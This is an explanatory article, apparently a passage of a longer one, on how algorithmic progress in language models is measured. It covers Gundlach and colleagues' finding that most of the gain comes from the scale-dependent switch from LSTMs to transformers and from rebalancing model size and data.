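# Scale-dependent algorithmic progress in AI and its reliance on growing compute

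## How algorithmic progress is measured

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. It is separate from progress in hardware, which makes each operation cheaper, and from growth in spending, which buys more operations. The fall has been very fast for language models by most published estimates, and forecasters often treat it as a steady trend that benefits all developers equally. But Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most of the measured gain came from two changes whose benefit grows with the computation a developer uses, so small developers gained far less than large ones.

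### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training here means pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. Loss is the model's average error at that task, so lower is better. Some error always remains because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no model can reliably predict which name follows "my sister is called". This remaining error is called the irreducible loss, and it depends on the text, not the model. Gundlach and colleagues set it at 1.9 for the web text they used, and the other estimates they list range from 1.68 to 2.01.

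The rest of the loss falls regularly as compute grows, and researchers fit a formula called a scaling law to this trend. Its simplest form is L = E + a/C^α, where L is the loss, E the irreducible loss, C the training compute, a a constant and α the scaling exponent. If α is 0.1, ten times as much compute removes about a fifth of the reducible loss, and halving that loss requires about a thousand times as much compute. On a plot of reducible loss against compute with both axes logarithmic, the law is a straight line, and α is its steepness.

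The LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard design for language before 2017, reads a text one step at a time and updates a fixed-size memory at each step. Useful information from the start of a passage can be lost during these updates. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, relates all positions in a text to one another directly, through a mechanism called attention. It can process a whole passage at once during training, though the computation attention requires grows with the square of the passage's length.

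### One number or a function

Researchers compare two training algorithms by measuring how much compute the newer one saves. Suppose an old algorithm reaches some loss with compute C, and a new one reaches the same loss with C/f(C). Then f is the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) function between them. "Algorithm" here means everything about training except the amount of compute, including the architecture and how a developer divides a compute budget between model size and data. Gundlach and colleagues distinguish this function from the CEG multiplier, which is its value at one amount of compute. For example, "four times as efficient" is a multiplier and does not specify the gain at any other scale.

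In a hypothetical example, an old and a new algorithm both have a scaling exponent of 0.1, and the new one needs a quarter of the compute to match the old one at 10¹⁶ FLOP. On logarithmic axes their lines are parallel, and the horizontal distance between them is the same everywhere. If the old algorithm instead has an exponent of only 0.075, with the same fourfold gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the lines diverge above that point and the gain grows with compute.

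| Old algorithm's compute (FLOP) | Gain, parallel lines | Gain, diverging lines |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 4× | 4× |
| 10²⁰ | 4× | 40× |
| 10²⁴ | 4× | 400× |

One small experiment is enough to measure algorithmic progress at every scale if the lines are parallel. If they diverge, that experiment understates progress at 10²⁴ FLOP by a factor of a hundred, and a measurement made at 10²⁴ FLOP overstates progress for a small laboratory by the same factor.

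Setting the two scaling laws equal gives the general rule. If the old exponent is α, the new one is β, and the irreducible loss is the same, then f(C) is proportional to C^(1 − α/β). If the exponents are equal, the power is zero, so f is constant and the innovation is scale-invariant. If β is larger, f grows with compute and the innovation is scale-dependent.

### The estimate of 22,000

Researchers infer algorithmic progress because they can't observe the quality of algorithms directly. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes it, they usually estimate how much improvement the measured inputs explain and attribute the rest to better methods. Economists estimate productivity in a similar way.

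Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain an estimate of this kind from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, a collaboration between the research group Epoch AI, MIT FutureTech and Northeastern University. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gathered about 400 models, mostly from published papers, and used the 231 for which they had the date, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the size of the training data and a score on one of three standard text collections. The models span 2012 to 2023.

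Their statistical model starts from a scaling law with separate terms for parameters N and data D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, this law relates loss to compute, with the compute divided between N and D. Ho and colleagues then replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the publication date. A 2020 model therefore counts as larger than a 2015 model with the same number of parameters, by a factor that depends only on the five-year gap. The fit implies that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

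Over about nine years, that pace compounds to a gain of about 22,000×. Ho and colleagues give this figure for 2014 to 2023, while Gundlach and colleagues give it for 2012 to 2023, the full span of the data. Ho and colleagues called it a naive extrapolation. They observed no gain of even 10,000× in their dataset, and they warned that the calculation does not account for the possibility that an innovation works better at one scale than at another.

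Ho and colleagues also estimated the transformer's contribution at 7.2× (interval 3.3× to 45.7×). Because successive gains multiply, it makes sense to divide the total by logarithms, which gives the transformer about 20 percent of the 22,000× gain. Their model treats the transformer as a fixed proportional cut in loss, which by construction keeps its scaling line nearly parallel to the LSTM's. The estimated gain therefore barely changes with compute, from 6.6× at 10²² FLOP to 7.2× at 10²⁵. They also tried three variants in which the scaling exponents could differ or change over time. These predicted held-out models only slightly less well than the preferred version, so the results are weak evidence for parallel lines over diverging ones.

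### How rising compute can look like the passage of time

Steven Byrnes gives a simple example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Suppose the field switches from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then changes only the size of its training runs until 2025. Byrnes argues that if the transformer's advantage is ten times larger at the 2025 scale than at the 2018 scale, Ho and colleagues' method would show a further tenfold algorithmic gain over those seven years, even though no algorithm had improved.

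Papers from any one year report models of many sizes, so a regression can separate the effect of compute from the effect of the date. If every model in the data were a transformer on one straight line, the fit should find the right slope and no progress over time. But if LSTMs and transformers have to share a slope, and transformers scale more steeply, the shared slope is too shallow for transformers, and large ones perform better than the fit predicts from their compute. Large models are also mostly recent, since the compute budgets of notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year, so the fit attributes the extra performance to the date. Ho and colleagues acknowledged the underlying difficulty that bigger training runs and better algorithms arrived together.

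The main alternative to fitting a statistical model has the same problem. Researchers pick a level of performance and track, year by year, the least compute any model needed to reach it. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu found that the compute needed for image recognition halved every 7.7 months at 60 percent accuracy and every 0.67 months at 88 percent. Either scale-dependent gains or a shortage of models near the top could produce this pattern. Newer data have not settled the question, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports too few starting models across different amounts of compute to analyze scale dependence.

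### Selection bias

Whitfill (2025) raises another objection about the slope in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. Ho and colleagues' model treats all developers in a given year as equally good, but they are not. A laboratory typically learns how good its methods are from small experiments and then decides how much data and compute to use. Algorithmic quality, which the dataset does not record, is then correlated with the recorded data and compute.

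The resulting error can go either way. If the better laboratories also use more data, the fit attributes too much of the improvement to data and understates algorithmic progress. If better methods let a laboratory use less data, the fit overstates it. In Whitfill's simulations, the fit estimated a true rate of 45 percent a year as 16.5 percent when the correlation between quality and data was 0.5, and as 93 percent when it was −0.5.

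Whitfill offers one clue to the size of the error. Controlled experiments, which hold the algorithm fixed, put the data exponent β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit put it at about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator, so a first-pass correction would divide the rate by about nine. Because the rate compounds, this would shrink the total from 22,000× to about 3×.

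A total that low is hard to believe, given that Ho and colleagues cite a translation test on which a transformer matched an earlier design with 61 times less compute. Whitfill presents the factor of nine as a rough first pass, since the two exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the range of model sizes in their data. Even so, Anson Ho called Whitfill's objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), which restates the old estimate as 3× a year, with an interval of 1.5× to 64× recalculated on updated data.

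### A first attempt to sort innovations by scale

Whitfill's preferred remedy is to run experiments in which the researcher chooses both the algorithm and the compute. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues had begun such experiments in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (May 2025). They called an innovation compute-independent if it gives similar gains at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps little or even hurts at low compute but gives large gains at high compute. They took published gains for seven innovations and tested five of the innovations on small language models, of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A gain below 1× means that the innovation made training less compute-efficient.

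| Innovation | Class | Gain from literature | Measured, 50M | Measured, 110M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | dependent | 20–50× | – | – |
| Mixture of experts (uses only some parameters for each piece of text) | dependent | 7–11× | – | – |
| Sparse attention (each position attends to a subset of earlier ones) | dependent | 4.8–7× | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention (shares stored values to save memory) | dependent | about 1× | 0.67× | 0.93× |
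| Rotary embeddings (a way to encode word order) | independent | 1.7× | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalization (rescales signals inside the network) | independent | 1.67× | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| FlashAttention (reduces memory traffic on the chip) | independent | 1× (but 2–4× faster) | 1.06× | 1.00× |

The large numbers in this table all come from other researchers' papers. The transformer's range, for example, rests on translation results from 2017, when a transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP did at least as well as a competing model trained with 7.7 × 10¹⁹. Such a comparison shows a large gain, but not that the gain grows with compute. The team tested two of the innovations it classed as compute-dependent. Both improved with model size, but neither got past break-even. These results fit the hypothesis but are far from demonstrating gains of 5× or 50× at larger scales.

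Gains in the other class may also depend on scale, despite its name. Layer normalization, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention together gave a 3.48× gain on the smaller model but only 1.80× on the larger, which suggests that their benefit may shrink as scale increases. It is hard to tell whether the drop is real, because the experiments covered only two model sizes and ran for 50,000 steps, while full training would take about 600,000.

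Josephson's summary for Epoch AI, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), put the compute-dependent share of the cumulative gain at "perhaps ~99%". The literature figures in the table give a log share of 86 to 89 percent. Both numbers have the same weaknesses as the literature estimates and depend on the assumption that gains from different papers multiply.

The experiments behind that summary were more limited than the ones in the table and used a single test model of about 165 million parameters. A commenter under a cross-post of Josephson's essay objected that only one of the innovations tested, multi-query attention, was classed as compute-dependent. Its purpose is to make a finished model cheaper to run, which the experiments did not measure. The revised paper added sparse attention and a second model size. This technically answers the objection, but the paper still did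 not test the transformer, on which most of the argument rests.

Gundlach and colleagues ran that test, with the 22,000× gain as the total to be explained. They wanted to know how much of it they could account for by removing known innovations from a modern model and measuring the loss from each removal. They also asked whether the gains came from many small improvements or a few large ones, and whether those gains stay the same as compute grows.

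## Small improvements and the switch from LSTMs to transformers

Gundlach and colleagues first studied small improvements in how developers build and train transformers. In experiments called ablations, they took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older counterpart, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss. For each version, they retuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. They trained on 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter.

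The comparison needs a loss that every version can reach, and the lowest such loss was 5.3. This is very weak performance, since a loss of 5.3 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 200 equally likely next tokens. The modern transformer reaches this loss with only about 10¹⁵ FLOP.

| Newer component | What it does | Older counterpart | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | controls which signals pass through each layer | GeLU, a simpler function | 1.17× |
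| Rotary encoding | marks word order by rotating vectors inside attention | sinusoidal encoding, which adds a wave pattern to the input | 1.44× |
| Earlier normalization | rescales signals before attention | rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
| RMSNorm | rescales signals without centering them on zero | layer normalization | 1.09× |
| AdamW | adapts the step size for each parameter | SGD, with one step size for all | 1.67× |
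| Cosine schedule | lowers the learning rate along a smooth curve | other ways of lowering it | under 1.05× |

None of these changes gave even a 2× gain, and some of the gains depend heavily on the setup. Gundlach and colleagues expect the benefit of rotary encoding to vary with the length of the text sequences, which was only 128 tokens here. They also gave SGD unusually favorable settings, including small batches, which Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto had recommended in 2025. SGD did very badly with batches of more than 128 examples, so a developer who used large batches would have gained far more than 1.67× by switching to AdamW.

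### Gains that do not multiply

To test the usual assumption that separate gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues used a "retro" transformer that undoes the post-2017 changes all at once. It goes back to GeLU, sinusoidal encoding, layer normalization after attention, and the original learning-rate schedule. Based on the separate ablations, the modern transformer should be 3.55× as efficient as the retro one, but the measured gain was only 1.33×.

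Multiplying the gains predicts a 21.7× improvement for the whole step from an LSTM to the modern transformer, but the measured gain was 7.9×. This is mostly the same shortfall as before, because the team made the prediction by measuring the step from the LSTM to the retro transformer as a whole, at about 6×, and multiplying it by the same 3.55×. Both predictions are therefore too high by a factor of about 2.7.

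Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall by analogy with a car. A Ford Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Measuring engine progress by that swap would therefore overestimate how much engines have improved, and the same goes for every other part. Similarly, an old component may hurt performance more in a modern transformer than it did alongside the components of its own time.

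The size of this effect is unclear. The 1.33× comes from lines fitted to many models. When the team compared individual training runs instead, the modern transformer was 2.7 times as efficient as the retro one, which is much closer to 3.55×. Sanderson and colleagues also found a combined gain of 3.48× on their smaller model, close to the 3.65× they would get by multiplying the three separate gains. Multiplying separate gains probably overstates progress, but perhaps by much less than the factor of 2.7 between 1.33× and 3.55×.

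A total of 7.9× is nearly 3,000 times smaller than the 22,000× that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain. The rest would have to come from innovations they did not test, or from larger gains at larger scale.

### The scaling runs

To see whether the gains grow, the team trained modern transformers, retro transformers and one-layer LSTMs at many sizes. The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 20.5 million. The team trained all of them on C4, a large collection of web text, with 40 tokens per parameter. It used about twice the recommended amount of data because a run that stops too early can miss its most efficient point, which a longer run would still pass through.

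For each family, the team tried eight learning rates at each of 11 widths in short runs, and used the results to set the learning rate at every size. They took most of the LSTM's other settings from a 2017 recipe by Melis and colleagues, one of the strongest from before transformers became dominant. Their main change was to turn off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training to keep it from memorizing a small dataset. Because the team had plenty of web text, dropout only did harm, and removing it cut a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

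The team then took the lowest loss each family reached at each amount of compute from 10¹⁶ FLOP upward, subtracted the irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted the formula L − 1.9 = A·C^(−α).

| Model | Exponent α | Coefficient A |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| LSTM, one layer | 0.067 | 39.7 |

The modern and retro transformers scale at almost the same rate. Their exponents imply that the modern version's advantage grows by only about 11 percent with each tenfold increase in compute, so the post-2017 changes, taken together, are close to scale-invariant. Transformers also scaled about equally well with SGD and AdamW. The LSTM's loss falls much more slowly as compute increases.

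### How the gain grows

The published fits are enough to calculate the gap between the LSTM and the modern transformer. Solving the formula for compute gives C = (A/(L − 1.9))^(1/α). At a loss of 5.3, the reducible loss is 3.4, so the transformer needs (86.2/3.4)^(1/0.093), or about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The LSTM needs (39.7/3.4)^(1/0.067), or about 8.5 × 10¹⁵.

| Loss | Reducible loss | Transformer (FLOP) | LSTM (FLOP) | Gain from rounded fits | Gain in the study |
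|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 3.4 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 8.5 × 10¹⁵ | 6.8× | 7.9× |
| 4.4 | 2.5 | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | 8.4 × 10¹⁷ | 25× | 29× |

The last two columns differ because even slight rounding of an exponent noticeably changes the result. Reducing the loss from 5.3 to 4.4 takes about 27 times as much compute for the transformer and nearly 100 times as much for the LSTM.

The gain grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39, so each tenfold rise in the transformer's compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. The CEG function uses the LSTM's compute instead, and a tenfold rise in that multiplies the gain by about 1.9.

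Both rows of the table go slightly beyond the data. The fits begin at 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is more than either model needs for a loss of 5.3, and comparing individual training runs at that loss gives 5.9× instead of 7.9×. The largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule, an eighth of what the LSTM would need to reach a loss of 4.4. The LSTM's slope is therefore fitted to a roughly tenfold range of compute. Its 95 percent confidence interval of ±0.001 reflects only the scatter of the points around the line, and Gundlach and colleagues expect tuning, the choice of irreducible loss and the dataset to matter more.

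### Is the LSTM baseline too weak?

The transformer's slope agrees with other work. Porian and colleagues, who used the same tokenizer and slightly different data, found exponents from 0.092 to 0.106. The LSTM's slope has no similar check, because very few researchers have published scaling laws for LSTM language models. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the slope. Poor settings have misled researchers before. They long thought SGD was inherently inferior for training transformers, until Srećković and colleagues found settings that nearly eliminated its disadvantage.

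The team also tried LSTMs with two layers instead of one, but these did worse at every size and scaled less steeply. Their published settings suggest a different problem with how the LSTM grows. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and the model stores a separate vector for each one. In the largest LSTM, with a width of 384, these vectors take up about 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters. That leaves only about 1.2 million for the recurrent layer, which combines information from different tokens. The largest transformer has more than half of its parameters outside the vocabulary table, because it gets deeper as it gets wider. So much of the transformer's extra compute goes into processing the text, while most of the LSTM's goes into a wider vocabulary table.

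The short sequences could bias the result in either direction. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), LSTMs did as well as transformers on tokens early in a passage but fell behind on later ones. Sequences of 128 tokens give the transformer little chance to use that advantage, so the gap may be larger on long texts. But the LSTM's training passes error signals back through only 32 tokens at a time, which makes longer patterns harder for it to learn.

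More recent work shows that an LSTM can do much better inside a different network. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) at Apple trained LSTMs with up to 7 billion parameters. Training an LSTM that large is normally impractical because it reads its input step by step. They treated all the steps as one system of equations and solved it in parallel by repeated approximation, which was up to 665 times faster. They also simplified the LSTM's internal connections and used it in place of attention inside a many-layered, transformer-style network. The 7-billion-parameter LSTM reached a perplexity (another measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 9.16, against 9.55 for a transformer of similar size.

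Training a 7-billion-parameter transformer on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. If Gundlach and colleagues' lines held at that scale, an LSTM would need about 2,600 times as much compute to match it. The Apple LSTM did slightly better than the transformer with far less compute than that, although parallel training adds some computation. This suggests that the old LSTM's shallow slope comes less from reading text step by step than from the rest of its design. It does not refute the historical claim, because Gundlach and colleagues asked how much better transformers were than the LSTMs people actually used.

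### Other measurements of the slope

Most earlier researchers thought that a better architecture lowers the loss without changing the scaling exponent. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) found almost the same exponent, about 0.066, for two-layer LSTMs, four-layer LSTMs and a related recurrent design. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) compared translation models with about 300 million parameters and found that one exponent fitted both a transformer and a hybrid with a transformer encoder and an LSTM decoder.

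Neither result is strong evidence against a difference between LSTMs and transformers. Both teams measured how loss falls with more data, not with more compute. Hestness and colleagues did not test a transformer, and the hybrid that Bansal and colleagues tested was half transformer. Bansal and colleagues also said they did not know whether their finding would hold for very different architectures.

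The closest precedent for Gundlach and colleagues' result is a speech study, *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021), which trained LSTMs and transformers to predict the next moments of an audio recording. The compute exponent was 0.167 for the LSTMs and 0.197 for the transformers, so halving the reducible loss took 63.5 times as much compute with an LSTM and 33.7 times as much with a transformer. The LSTMs were better at small sizes, but the trends implied that transformers would overtake them.

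Droppo and Elibol's LSTMs could have several layers, with normalization and shortcut connections between them, so the difference in slope is not limited to the bare one-layer design. But the difference is smaller in their data, where the exponents imply that the transformer's relative efficiency grows about 1.5-fold with each tenfold rise in compute, compared with 2.4-fold in Gundlach and colleagues' fits.

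Newer recurrent networks have closed most of the gap. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with the xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM, in 672 training runs, with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. The version studied can process a passage in parallel during training. The xLSTM reached a lower loss at every amount of compute. At 22 tokens per parameter, its exponent was 0.047, against 0.050 for the transformer. (These exponents are not comparable with 0.093 and 0.067 because Beck and colleagues did not subtract an irreducible loss.) This difference would shift relative efficiency toward the transformer by only about 16 percent for each tenfold rise in compute.

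Some designs may scale even better than the transformer. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) projects that, at 70 billion parameters, a model combining recurrent layers with attention would need about half as much data as a transformer, and that the saving grows with size. A purely recurrent model starts behind the transformer at 1 billion parameters but overtakes it at larger sizes. These savings are extrapolated from a fitted scaling law, so they carry the same kind of risk as extrapolating the LSTM's line.

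Researchers still disagree about whether architecture can change the slope much. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that generic mechanisms fix the exponents of current language models, and architecture and data mainly affect the coefficients. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, report that architecture can change the exponents, and that the largest changes come from models that grow during training. One such model, with 7.4 billion parameters, matched a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks, using about one-twentieth of the compute.

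Both papers give depth an important role. Liu and Gore attribute part of the fall in loss to averaging across a transformer's many layers, while Chen and colleagues attribute their gains to greater usable depth. An LSTM with a fixed single layer can't benefit in either way, so it could plausibly scale differently from a transformer.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach compared the study's small-scale results with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition. Since 2024, entrants have competed to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The main track allows about 124 million active parameters, and everyone uses the same data. Using the competition's detailed records of every winning entry, Gundlach estimated that nearly all of the speedup came from using fewer operations.

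Gundlach estimates progress at this scale at about 1.6× a year from 2019 to 2026, with model size and data held fixed. The MIT experiments imply almost the same rate, 1.58× a year, for models that use around 10¹⁸ FLOP. This agreement is partly a coincidence, because the MIT figure covers 2012 to 2023 and includes the switch to transformers. For the years both cover, 2019 to 2023, the experiments imply a total gain of 2.85×, while the speedrun rate implies 6.77×. Gundlach suspects that some of the difference comes from tricks that only suit the benchmark, but thinks the experiments probably also missed some innovations.

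The speedrun shows no strong scale dependence. Gains were similar in a second track for models of about 350 million parameters and when contributors tried the methods on a model with 1.5 billion. If anything, they were slightly larger in the small models. Keller Jordan, who founded the competition, has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to work at larger scale. Some, such as a special adjustment to the learning rate, may help only at one model size. The MIT team would tend to miss changes like these because they chose historically important innovations, and developers are unlikely to keep a method that stops working as models grow.

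The speedrun also can't show whether another change like the switch to transformers is possible. Entrants win by training a small model quickly, so they have no reason to adopt a method that helps only with a thousand times more compute.

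## Rebalancing model size and data, and the reconstructed total

The other scale-dependent change that Gundlach and colleagues identify corrects how developers divide their compute between a larger model and more training data, without adding a new component.

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer who enlarges a model must train it on less text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into the model. Under their formula, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, so the same tenfold increase would raise each roughly 3.2 times. This recipe became known as Chinchilla scaling, after the model they trained with it.

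Later researchers traced Kaplan's error mainly to the use of small models and to two choices that affect small models most. Kaplan and colleagues left the vocabulary table out of their parameter counts, although it makes up much of a small model. They also gave every run the same warmup, the initial period when the learning rate rises. A fixed warmup takes up much of a short run, so at small compute budgets it most hurts the results of larger models trained briefly. Both choices make the best model for a small budget look smaller than it is, which exaggerates how fast the best size grows with compute.

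### What the mistake cost

Gundlach and colleagues calculate the cost of this mistake instead of measuring it. They take Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula as the truth:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Then they insert Kaplan's allocation, which is N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27. The result is the loss a developer would reach by following Kaplan. With the best allocation, the same formula reduces to a simple power law, and a loss of L takes 5.4 × 10¹⁹/(L − 1.69)^6.5 FLOP. Dividing the compute Kaplan's developer spent by this amount gives the gain from rebalancing:

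M(C) = 1.85 × 10⁻²⁰ × C × (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756)^6.512

The two terms in the bracket are the loss from having too few parameters and the loss from having too little data. Under Kaplan's allocation, they are 0.09 and 0.43 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the study's figure for a leading model in 2023, so the shortage of data adds over four times as much loss as the shortage of parameters. The best allocation reaches the same total loss with 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, a gain of 3.7×.

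| Compute (FLOP) | Kaplan: parameters, tokens | Best: parameters, tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.7 million, 960 million | 10 million, 170 million | 2.6× |
| 10¹⁹ | 270 million, 6.2 billion | 230 million, 7.3 billion | 1.0× |
| 10²¹ | 7.7 billion, 22 billion | 1.8 billion, 91 billion | 1.8× |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 50 billion, 43 billion | 5.8 billion, 370 billion | 3.7× |
| 10²³ | 220 billion, 75 billion | 15 billion, 1.1 trillion | 7.3× |
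| 10²⁴ | 1.2 trillion, 140 billion | 41 billion, 4.0 trillion | 18× |

The two recipes nearly coincide around 10¹⁹ FLOP, which may be why the error lasted two years. Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the error made little difference until training runs were very large, and that finding it required many expensive runs. At larger scales, the shortage of data dominates and the gain approaches 3.2× for each tenfold rise in compute. The 2.6× at 10¹⁶ FLOP is less reliable because Kaplan's formula leaves out the vocabulary table, which probably makes these tiny models look smaller than they would have been.

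The calculation also assumes that developers followed Kaplan's formula exactly, but nobody knows which recipe many of them used. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. Under Kaplan's formula, it would have had about 510 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens. By the same method, rebalancing GPT-3 would have saved about 3× in compute, compared with 11× for a model that followed Kaplan's formula exactly and used the same training compute.

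### The total

For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a gain of 352× to the switch from the LSTM to a transformer trained by Kaplan's recipe, 3.7× to rebalancing model size and data, and 2.6× to everything else. These multiply to about 3,360×, compared with the 22,000× estimate they set out to explain. At the small scale of their experiments, all the innovations on their list together give less than 100×.

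Uncertainty about which developers followed Kaplan hardly affects the total. The team's experiments gave the transformers plenty of data, so they measure the whole gain from replacing the LSTM with a well-balanced transformer, which extrapolates to about 1,300× at the 2023 scale. Dividing this by the 3.7× gain from rebalancing gives the transformer's share, 352×. If developers had never followed Kaplan, there would be no rebalancing gain, and the transformer's share would be the full 1,300×.

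Many commentators cite figures from the first version of the study, which were higher:

| | Revised, 2023 | First version, 2023 | First version, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer and rebalancing together | 1,300× | 2,700× | about 8,500× |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 2.6× | 2.5× |
| Total | 3,360× | 6,930× | 21,400× |
| Log share of the two changes | 88% | 89% | 91% |

The 21,400× figure applies to 2025 compute, while the older estimate of 22,000× ends in 2023, so their closeness does not show that the estimates agree. Compared like for like, the estimates differ by a factor of about 6.5 in the revised version.

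The 88 percent is a share of the gain's logarithm, so without the two changes developers would have kept a gain of only 2.6×, rather than 12 percent of the total, or about 400×.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses the first version to estimate the gain from 2017 to 2025 if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The gain would have been 155× instead of 21,400×, and nearly all of it would still have come from the transformer. The revised fits give about 160×.

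### How firm the total is

An LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match a 2023 transformer, over a hundred million times the compute of the team's largest LSTM run. Over such a long extrapolation, a small error in slope causes a large error in the total.

To test this, Gundlach and colleagues raised and lowered the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25 percent. When they kept the curve fixed at its measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they kept the formula's coefficient fixed instead, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×.

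The narrower range is more informative because changing the exponent alone also moves the curve at the scales where the team measured the loss. If the whole change is attributed to one exponent, the predicted reducible loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP shifts by about 27 percent, which the measurements rule out. But even the narrower range has an upper end 74 times its lower end and includes 22,000×, so the study doesn't establish whether a gap of 6.5× remains unexplained. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the measured gain in every version of the test.

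### Mixture of experts

The largest item in the 2.6× is the mixture of experts (MoE), which Gundlach and colleagues count as a constant 2×. In an MoE model, a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts, so a developer can add parameters without adding much compute. The team didn't test MoE models and based the 2× on earlier papers, most of which reported gains of 2× or less.

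Small experiments would probably have missed the gain from mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 models for *Slicing and Dicing* and found that MoE models with 10 million or 20 million active parameters did no better than dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. From 50 million upward, even badly configured MoE models often beat dense ones. When the team trained the small models on 5 to 20 times more data, the results resembled those at 50 million, so the threshold seems to depend more on compute than on model size.

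Two other groups find gains well above 2× that keep growing. For *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues at Ant Group trained over 300 models and fitted a formula for the gain of mixture-of-experts (MoE) models over dense ones. It predicts a gain of more than 7× at 10²² FLOP for a model that activates about 3 percent of its experts. They checked this by training an MoE model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The MoE model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute.

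Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, estimate 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP and over 40× beyond 10²⁵. Their models had only 129 million to 3.7 billion parameters in total. The higher figure is also doubtful because their fit puts the irreducible loss at 0.47, while the lowest of the other estimates for web text is 1.68. At 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, their fit predicts a loss of 1.37, which would be impossible if those other estimates applied to their data.

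The gain from MoE grows slowly in both studies. For each tenfold increase in compute, it rises by about 15 percent in Krajewski and colleagues' figures and by about a quarter in Tian and colleagues' formula, while the transformer's gain over the LSTM rises 2.4-fold. Growth this slow requires exponents that differ by about 10 percent or less, so it is nearly compatible with *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper that describes conditions in which extra experts mainly change a scaling law's constants rather than its exponents.

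Some earlier researchers predicted that the advantage would vanish in very large models. Krajewski and colleagues argue that this prediction came from holding training data fixed at 130 billion tokens while the models grew, which left the largest ones badly undertrained.

Forethought concludes that the MIT study understates how much progress depends on scale. Replacing 2× with 7× would raise the 2023 total to about 12,000×, and counting MoE as scale-dependent would raise the scale-dependent log share to 97 percent. But the better recipes for scaling MoE experts mostly came after 2023, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, so they are more relevant to progress since then than to the 22,000× figure.

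### Better data

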